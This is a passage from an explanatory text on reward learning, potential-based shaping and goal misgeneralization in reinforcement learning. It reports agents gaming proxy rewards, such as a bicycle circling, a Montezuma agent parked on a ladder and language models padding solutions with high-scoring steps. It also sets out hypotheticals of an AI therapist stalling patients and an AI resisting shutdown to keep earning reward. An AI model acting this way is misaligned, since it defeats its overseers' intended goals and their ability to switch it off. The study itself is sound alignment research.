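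A smaller error in the proxy would also have trapped the agent. Under a condition that Marklund and colleagues derive in an appendix, staying beats moving as soon as the proxy reward in the instrumental state exceeds 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99, which is 1% of the terminal reward. The degree of conflation is small too. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the instrumental state has a value of 97.06 and the terminal state 99.03. These values are close because the two states are a single step apart. Mixing about 6% of these values into the true reward gives the proxy in the table, and 2.1% would be enough to trap the agent.

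The first theorem generalizes this to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best for the proxy has a true average of −1. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², which for a 6% mix means an M of roughly 2,400. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since the agent above is already stuck at M = 100.

Marklund and colleagues also explain the result geometrically. They draw each policy as a point in a triangle, where its distance from each corner shows how much time the agent spends in the corresponding state. Since the agent can't spend much time in the terminal state under any policy, the available points form a flat sliver along the side opposite that state's corner. The best policy for a reward function is the point in the sliver that lies furthest in the direction set by that function. The true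 reward points almost straight at the terminal corner, and a slight tilt towards value moves the best point from the top of the sliver to the instrumental corner.

The trap depends on how much weight the agent gives later steps, and an average over all time gives them as much weight as the next one. For an agent in the instrumental state with the same proxy but γ = 0.9, staying would be worth 50, but the 100 from the next step would alone be worth 90, so the agent would move on. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 500 and always moving only about 203, so the agent stays.

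### How human choices produce conflation

Designers can create such a proxy by hand when they reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with reward functions that a program learns from people. In a common method, people see two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The program then looks for a reward function r̂ that explains the choices, on the assumption that

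P(choose clip h over clip h′) = σ( total r̂ in h − total r̂ in h′ )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability.

A formula that predicts which of two clips people will prefer only from the rewards in each clip ignores what might happen next. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the example of a robot that should reach the corner of a grid, where the only reward is. If the robot doesn't reach the corner in either clip, the formula implies that people don't care whether it moves towards the corner or away from it, but people would prefer to see it approach.

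In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that people instead judge a clip by its rewards plus the value they assign to its last state. This is the planner's score from the delivery example, without the discount. The value term reflects what a person believes about the environment. In one of their examples, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step to the left edge of the grid, and the other shows two steps in another direction. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the longer clip despite its lower total reward, while someone who thinks the robot will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, will prefer the shorter one.

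The second theorem of Marklund and colleagues covers the case where people choose in this way but the program is designed as if they don't. Suppose two clips each show one step from the same state s₀, one to s₁ and the other to s₁′. A person compares r(s₀) + V*(s₁) with r(s₀) + V*(s₁′). The reward in s₀ cancels, so the choice depends only on the two values. The program attributes the same choice to a difference between r̂(s₁) and r̂(s₁′). With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1.

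According to the third theorem, this learned reward leads to the worst possible policy in the three-state example for any ε between 0 and 1, if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) ÷ (1 − ε²). At ε = 0.01, an M of 1.02 is enough. Longer clips contain more true reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest learning both a reward function and a value function from the choices. They prove that if the two functions together explain a person's preferences between clips, the reward function ranks possible futures as that person would, even if the person is wrong about the environment. If someone mistakenly believes that the robot will reappear on the right, a high value for the left edge explains their choice without a false reward there. The proof assumes that some reward function can express the person's preferences and that the person judges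 every clip by the same expectations about the future. Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating reward from value perfectly may be too hard in practice, so they stress the harm that slightly conflating the two can do.

### When conflation does harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that made conflating means with ends harmful in their example, even though it rewards an agent for being in states that people consider promising. The states with high reward were hard to revisit, and the agent could stay indefinitely in a state with high value but a reward well below average.

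Some video games have both properties. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) trained agents on reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows a high proxy reward as the agent climbs, which Marklund and colleagues take as a sign of conflation. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a suspect's window without catching the suspect. The 2018 study found persistent failures like these only when the researchers had stopped collecting human feedback. While people kept comparing new clips, they could correct the learned reward.

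Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and might ask them to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for longer. If the learned reward favours short periods of resistance, the therapist could earn it indefinitely by never moving patients on to longer ones. A cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. In the second, people want an AI to shut down, and the proxy gives some reward for steps towards shutdown. The AI then has a reason to keep running so it can keep taking those steps. This differs from the usual argument that an AI will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goals while switched off.

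These cases illustrate the argument but don't prove it. The first theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem about environments with the two properties to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mix of reward and value. The paper doesn't test how often conflation causes harm in practice, though its numbers show that a small error can be enough to cause harm, and the ladder suggests that trained agents can make a similar mistake. An agent may also treat means as ends when its training reward is correct. For example, an agent rewarded for opening chests may keep collecting keys it doesn't need.

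### Paying for progress

Designers may reward intermediate steps because an agent may otherwise wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) use the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal to explain the danger of doing this and a remedy. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the bicycle collects more reward by repeating this forever than by finishing. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm found that a simulated bicycle with a similar reward drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

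A related problem can occur in language models. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, using a second network to score each step of a solution for correctness. When they valued a solution by the sum of these scores, the models learned to produce high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. They avoided this by valuing a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so that adding good steps couldn't raise its value. The models had collected rewards for the means while neglecting the end, though this isn't conflation as defined above, because the network's scores measured correctness and not expected future reward.

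*Potential-based shaping* fixes the bicycle problem. It uses the bonus from the corridor example, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. A step back now carries an extra penalty of 3, so going forward and back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over three steps, the added terms are

( γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ) + γ( γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ) + γ²( γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

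Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If γ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks towards 0 as the path gets longer, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. If an episode can end in different states, the potential has to be 0 in all of them, or the agent could gain by choosing where to end.

The Bellman equation gives the same result for individual actions. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q(s, a) turns it into the equation for the task with the bonus, so the new action value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the best action stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for the action values of every policy, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the original 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, also proved that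 without further knowledge of the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of bonus will preserve the best policy.

In the three-state example, we can use V* as the potential. With no discount, the bonus is 97.06 for moving from the common to the instrumental state, 1.97 for moving on to the terminal state, and −99.03 for returning to the common state. These bonuses add up to 0 over the cycle, so always moving still gives an average reward of 0.97 per step. Staying in the instrumental state brings no bonus, because the potential doesn't change, so the agent receives −1 per step. The agent therefore does better by moving on, but it would stay in the instrumental state if it were rewarded for value itself rather than for changes in value.

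A reward learned from people could in principle have this harmless form. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who choose between clips according to how much worse each action was than the best one available. A program built on the assumption that people add up rewards then learns the *advantage* of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), and uses it as the reward. Marklund and colleagues note that maximizing the exact advantage preserves the best policy, but that agents trained on an approximation did poorly in several tasks with episodes that end.

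*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a designer can give a Q-learning agent the same advice through a shaping bonus or through its initial value estimates. Suppose one agent receives the bonus, while another receives no bonus but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its value estimates for every action in s. Given the same experiences, both agents make identical corrections to their estimates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities, as long as these depend only on differences between action values. A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are useful, and experience can correct it. A bonus for being in a state changes the task, so further learning only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

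Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to language models that reason in steps. In *Rewarding Progress*, they argue that a step should be rewarded for how much it changes the chance of a correct answer, not for the chance itself. Otherwise a bad step in a promising solution can score higher than a good step in a poor one. In their experiments, adding rewards for progress made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as rewarding only final answers, and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

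Progress also depends on which model finishes the solution. A very capable model can succeed after almost any step and a very weak one fails whatever the step, so neither model's chance of success can be used to tell good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model of intermediate strength. *SHAPE* (2026) builds on potential-based shaping more directly, with a discount that depends on the length of each stretch of reasoning, so that progress made in fewer words receives a larger reward.

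### When the route changes

The guarantee for potential-based shaping holds under any dynamics if the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches, but it can fail if the reward function stores a fixed number for each action. In the shaped corridor, every step down earned 0 and every step up earned less. Suppose a program learns these numbers as rewards for the actions "down" and "up", and someone then swaps the controls, so that "down" moves the agent up. An agent retrained on the learned reward will still press "down" everywhere and move away from the bottom cell, because the reward favors pressing "down", which moved the agent toward that cell only under the old dynamics.

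*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) studies this problem in simulated environments. Its method infers a reward function from expert demonstrations and splits it into a reward term and a shaping term. If the reward term can depend only on the current state, the shaping term has to represent the value function. With this restriction, and under conditions that include deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state, the method recovers both the true reward and the value function, each up to a constant.

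In one test, the expert had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a goal. The researchers then moved the wall, so that the only way through was on the right, and trained new agents on the learned rewards. Only agents whose rewards depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action favored the old path, which was now blocked.

In another test, the demonstrations showed a four-legged robot running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn its body and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130, while a policy copied from the original demonstrations scored −59. Separating the goal from the means of reaching it had preserved enough of the goal for the robot to find a new way of moving, but not enough to match an agent trained on the true reward, which scored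 316.

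## Which goal is learned when several fit the training reward

An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when the trainer rewards only the intended outcome and none of the steps toward it. Reward affects an agent only through the situations it meets in training, and an agent could earn exactly the same reward in all of them by pursuing either of two different goals.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A reward for reaching the right-hand end would therefore have given the agent the same 10 at the same step in every training level. As in Turner's example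 of a goal that is the only red object around, more training on such levels can't favour one goal over the other. Which goal the agent learns depends on chance and on the network's *inductive biases*, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

After training on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles on the way. This is goal misgeneralization, as distinct from a capability failure, such as an agent getting stuck. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach much worse states.

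In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation. One of their examples arose by accident in an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, often alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, so that failure did not meet the condition.

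### Which proxies win

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach general skills, and a proxy goal that coincides with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn proxies that rest on simpler features, suit the network's inductive biases, or are *denser*, meaning the agent achieves them more often. An agent can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is a better guide. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a robot that relies on a background texture instead of the shape and position of the object it should pick up.

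In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent controlling a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large, probably because the corner remained a good place to start looking even though the cheese was not always there.

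A second maze had no favoured location. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward doesn't make this choice wrong, since a trainer might have wanted the agent to seek either yellow things or lines.

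Colour doesn't always influence an agent's choice more than shape does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, then tested them on pairs of other objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest. These results are compatible with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used different objects and a different training set-up. But they make a general rule about colour and shape unlikely.

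The agents' choices were also surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training had required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger difference in scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure covers 108 agents, most of which had trained on two goals in sequence.

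In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, the proxy goal of collecting keys was a means to the intended goal of opening chests. The agent received reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reversed that ratio. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

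Suppose a training level has four keys and eight chests. Each key opens one chest, so a key is worth about as much as the reward for opening a chest. If a later level has eight keys and four chests, the last four keys are worth nothing. An agent that still values every key as much as a chest is using a value that was accurate in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because this goal is denser than opening chests.

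Goal misgeneralization can occur even when training contains the information needed to tell two goals apart. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but bring no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields instead of apples after the monsters were gone. In training they had received reward for apples and never for shields, but collecting too many shields had reduced their reward only slightly. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

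An agent can also learn the right goal but rely on the wrong cue to pursue it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes agents that reach the maximum score in the video game Pong by using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. If the opponent stopped tracking the ball, such an agent would miss it because it misjudged the ball's position, and the miss would not show that the agent had a different goal.

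### The critic stops at the wall and the actor walks on

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic share an image-processing network. Langosco and colleagues examined them separately to see whether they had learned the same proxy.

To test the critic, they recorded its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, where the reward had always been, than elsewhere. But the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic valued an image of the end wall without a coin as highly as one with a coin, even though there was no prospect of reward without the coin.

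Langosco and colleagues also measured how strongly each pixel affected the critic's value estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The results are hard to interpret because dangerous buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. They conclude only that the wall appears to matter more than the coin.

If the actor shared the critic's apparent goal, it should stop at the end wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent then continued into states to which the critic assigned lower values. The training reward was for getting the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues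 call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor learns from the critic, which learns from the reward.

They attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases in the two parts. The five-cell corridor suggests how this could happen. At γ = 0.9, the critic has to learn three different values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so it needs some sign of its distance from the end. The actor only has to learn to step down. If someone extended the corridor below the rewarded cell, an actor with this rule would keep walking past it. In CoinRun, a wall is a good sign that the coin is near, while "go right" works almost everywhere. Each training episode also ended at the coin, so the actor got no training on what to do beyond the wall.

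*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It found that actors and critics with separate networks specialize in different information, and that actors benefit from learning what stays the same across levels. In CoinRun, the coin's direction is constant, but its distance changes at every step.

Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. The critic's estimates need not describe what the agent will do, because only the actor chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

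The critic would be a better guide to the goal of an agent that plans. If the value is 10 at the wall and 6 beyond it, an agent that scores plans with its critic, like the delivery robot, would prefer a plan that ends at the wall, other things being equal. The same critic can therefore reveal one agent's goal and mislead about another's, depending on whether the agent uses it to choose what to do.

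The critic also matters if training continues. With these values and the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, stepping through the wall gives a temporal-difference error of 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 10, or about −4, which would make the actor less likely to take that step again. The actor would start to learn the critic's proxy, while the missing reward would lower the critic's estimate of the wall's value. Their learning rates would determine which change came first.

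The experiment used one game and one training method, so it doesn't establish how often actors and critics disagree. "Move right" is also a hypothesis about the actor. The permeable wall ruled out the goal of reaching the wall, but the actor may just have a habit of pressing right, with no destination.

### Goal or fixed rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to decide between a goal and a habit. They compare two explanations of a *trajectory*, the sequence of observations and actions that a system produces. The system may be an *agent*, which chooses actions that serve some goal, or a *device*, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

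P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) ÷ ( p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ) )

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ averaged over a list of possible goals, and p_device(τ) is its probability averaged over a set of possible rules. Agents may make mistakes, so the calculation also averages over different error rates.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. A device's next move depended only on its last move and on what it was facing. This still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the explanation with the lower number is better:

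| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also counts as goal-directed, because a simple rule can't easily explain how the system reached that balloon. In another case, the system headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Assuming a single goal throughout, the agent explanation scored 92.14, worse than the device explanation at 64.49. When goals were allowed to change, the agent explanation scored 30.30, better than the device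 explanation.

Langosco and colleagues build this test into their definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that an agent earn low reward in the new environment while its trajectories fit the agent explanation better than the device explanation. They checked the definition on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that an agent produced the path was 0.9999 for paths to the goal in its usual place, for paths to a moved goal, and for paths to the old place after the goal had moved. It was only 0.067 for a path that was random until it reached a familiar route. The researchers generated all these paths by rule, so the result shows that the test separates idealized cases but not that it works on trained networks. They acknowledge that a useful list of possible goals is hard to write down and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

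Orseau and colleagues didn't apply the test to the CoinRun agent, and the result isn't obvious. Always moving right is as simple a rule as turning at walls, though dodging enemies takes a more complicated one. They argue that even a purely reactive system can be easier to describe by its goal. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without any search, and saying that it wants to win describes it much more briefly than listing its weights. On this view, the CoinRun actor could have a goal without planning towards it, but the test's result would depend on which goals and rules the observer included.

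Later measures, such as the one by MacDermott and colleagues, make similar comparisons. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures how much more likely a policy is to be sampled by a more goal-directed method than by a less goal-directed one.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

A trajectory doesn't identify a single reward function, even when it clearly comes from an agent. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the observed behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choices. And the same behaviour may be optimal for two quite different rewards, such as one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the wall when the coin is next to the wall.

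An agent's choices can't reveal whether all its rewards have been doubled, but this ambiguity is harmless. Moving the coin can resolve a second kind of ambiguity, whether the agent is seeking the coin or the wall. Langosco and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to this second kind, which lasts only until the agent meets a situation where the two goals require different actions.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. If an observer sees only which actions are optimal, the reward could be any function that makes the same actions optimal. If the agent also makes mistakes, and makes them less often when they lose more reward, its behaviour reveals more about the reward, but potential-based shaping still leaves that behaviour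 unchanged.

Knowing the agent's action values exactly would remove the ambiguity due to shaping, but not all ambiguity. In the corridor, stepping down from s2 always leads to s3. If rewards can depend on the next state, a reward function could therefore assign 1,000 to stepping down from s2 and arriving in s1 without changing any action value. If someone then swapped the controls, stepping down from s2 would earn that reward every time. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any change in the dynamics and any choice of expected rewards where the dynamics have changed, some reward function produces those rewards and still fits the old action values exactly. Exact action values for the old environment therefore don't determine what the agent's goal should be in the new one. The theorem requires rewards that can vary with the next state, so Fu and colleagues' restriction to state-only rewards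 rules out this ambiguity.

Comparisons between clips can in theory do better, partly because people make mistakes. If people always chose the clip with the higher total reward, their choices would show only how the clips rank. If they make more mistakes when the totals are close, the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart the totals are. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between clips of every length, determine the reward for every possible step. The result assumes that people judge clips by reward alone, which Marklund and colleagues dispute, and that the learning program has exactly the right model of people's mistakes.

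This ambiguity doesn't matter if the only aim is to find the best policy in the same environment, since the same actions are best there under most of the reward functions that fit the data. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments if the reward function will be used elsewhere. Training an agent on levels that separate the coin from the wall applies the same idea.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

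When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. But trainers have to know which levels to include. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a training method that looks for useful levels automatically.

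They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C of the return it could have earned from the true goal. In the remaining levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, C is 0.5, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If every level it meets after training is distinguishing, it may lose more than 0.5 on average.

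Their first theorem makes this precise. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share after training, and ε how far below the best possible average return training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best return in training, pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards, and falls short of the best true return by more than βC. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on inductive biases.

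The alternative is to minimize the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in the same level. The agent trains on levels that an imaginary adversary picks to make its regret as large as possible. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze would soon face only mazes where ignoring it greatly reduces its return. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best true return after training, whatever the mix of levels.

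An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, including every distinguishing one. If the agent can't see the whole level, a weaker guarantee holds. The adversary must be able to produce the relevant levels, and the reward in them must be correct, which is a strong assumption about rare cases that perhaps nobody has considered.

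Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it is usually on a dish. The third, a version of Keys and Chests, has three keys and ten chests in most training levels and the reverse in the test. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to goal misgeneralization until this share reached about 1% with the dish and about 10% in the other two worlds, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

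The regret-based methods kept a store of levels where the agent had done badly and trained it on them repeatedly. One of these methods, ACCEL, also made small edits to these levels to create similar ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did well in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing, as long as a separate algorithm gave it the exact best return for each level.

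That information is rarely available in practice, so the more realistic versions estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest the agent had ever achieved there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. Suppose a level has three chests, and an agent focused on collecting keys has never opened more than one. Its true regret is two chests, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary has no reason to choose the level again.

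The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find, and the simpler methods needed these levels to be more common. If training contained no such levels, replaying old ones couldn't help. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese, but a designer has to allow such edits.

### Other remedies

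More varied training also helped in Shah and colleagues' own CoinRun experiment, as it had in the experiment with monsters. But designers have to anticipate what will change. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants instead of learning to arrange meetings the way its user prefers. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

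How much variation an agent needs also depends on the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents that learned to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt. This shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. Rewarding agents for using tools only when necessary also removed the shortcut without reducing performance, but such a reward helps only if the designer already knows which shortcut to discourage.

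A different type of model may learn a different proxy from the same data. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared neural networks with ensembles of decision trees on a task where an agent has to pick up the ball named in its instructions. The trees relied mainly on the target ball and then on the instruction, while the neural networks relied heavily on what surrounded the ball. The trees did better on this task, but their bias may not suit others.

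An agent could also keep several hypotheses about its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward. Their algorithm compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at an example of each, and the agent trained further on the chosen one.

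| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

Standard training's small lead over random jumps may come entirely from avoiding hazards. The agent that pursued the chosen candidate also turned back for coins it had passed, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages alone. But the algorithm is proprietary, the company that developed it ran the test, and the agent had access to the new levels before the final test. The method can help an agent only if the intended goal is among the candidates.

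If no one can prepare the agent for the new levels, it might ask for help when it is unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this in CoinRun with an expert that could choose actions for the agent. The agent asked for help when its action probabilities were unusually uncertain, and even rare requests improved its results. It made most of these requests at the far right wall, after it had already run past the coin.

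## Values that take a goal as input

Training fixed what the CoinRun critic valued, and researchers had to work out afterwards what that was. Designers can instead give a value function the current goal as an extra input, so that one network can hold values for many goals and switch between them.

The *goal-conditioned value function* Q(s, a, g) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting to reach goal g, when only reaching g earns a reward. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, Q(s2, down, bottom) is 0.9 and Q(s2, down, top) is 0.73. Changing the goal input from "bottom" to "top" reverses the agent's direction in every cell. The same change took three separate edits in an ordinary table of action values. The goal input seems to meet the three criteria for an explicit goal almost by design, but whether changing it redirects the agent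 depends on how the agent has learned to use it.

### Turning failures into training data

An agent that earns reward only at its goal learns very little until it gets there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a random target. A 40-bit string has about a trillion possible values, so the agent will practically never find the target by chance.

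Their solution is to relabel failed attempts. Suppose the string starts at 000, the goal is 111, and the agent flips the first bit and then the second. It ends at 110, having received −1 twice. The algorithm stores this attempt and a copy in which the goal is 110. In the copy, the second flip reaches the goal and earns 0 instead of −1. Temporal-difference learning can now raise the value of flipping the second bit when the string is 100 and the goal is 110. A hockey player learns in a similar way from a shot that misses to the right, because the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

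Relabelling is valid because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do. Flipping the second bit turns 100 into 110 whatever the goal was. The learning method must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose, as *Q-learning* can. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) identifies two further assumptions: each goal has a yes-or-no reward, and the designer can supply a function that maps any state to the one goal it achieves.

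A standard Q-learning network solved the bit problem only up to 13 bits, while the same network with relabelling easily solved it with 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it, although half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the arm's grip. Even when only one target position mattered, the arm learned faster if it also trained on others.

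### Goals the agent sets for itself

Someone still has to decide which goals to train on and how to reward the agent for reaching them. *World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James, 2022) leaves much of this to the agent. At the end of each episode, the agent adds the final state to a list of internal goals. It begins each episode by picking a goal from the list. It then learns from the ordinary task reward, except that it gives itself a large penalty if the episode ends at any other goal.

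Suppose each move gives a reward of −0.1, stopping at A gives 10, and stopping at B gives 0. Without the penalty for stopping at A when the goal is B, the agent would still do best by stopping at A, so the goal input would make no difference. The penalty makes stopping at A a bad choice in that case, so the agent learns the way to both places.

If A is two moves away and B is five, the value for goal A is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 and the value for goal B is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the largest of these values, here 9.8, is the ordinary value of the state in the current task. Each value is the reward at the goal minus the penalty for the moves needed to reach it, so if the trainer moves the reward of 10 from A to B, the agent can replace the old final reward with the new one. The value for goal A becomes −0.2 and the value for goal B becomes 9.5, and the agent heads for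 B without further training.

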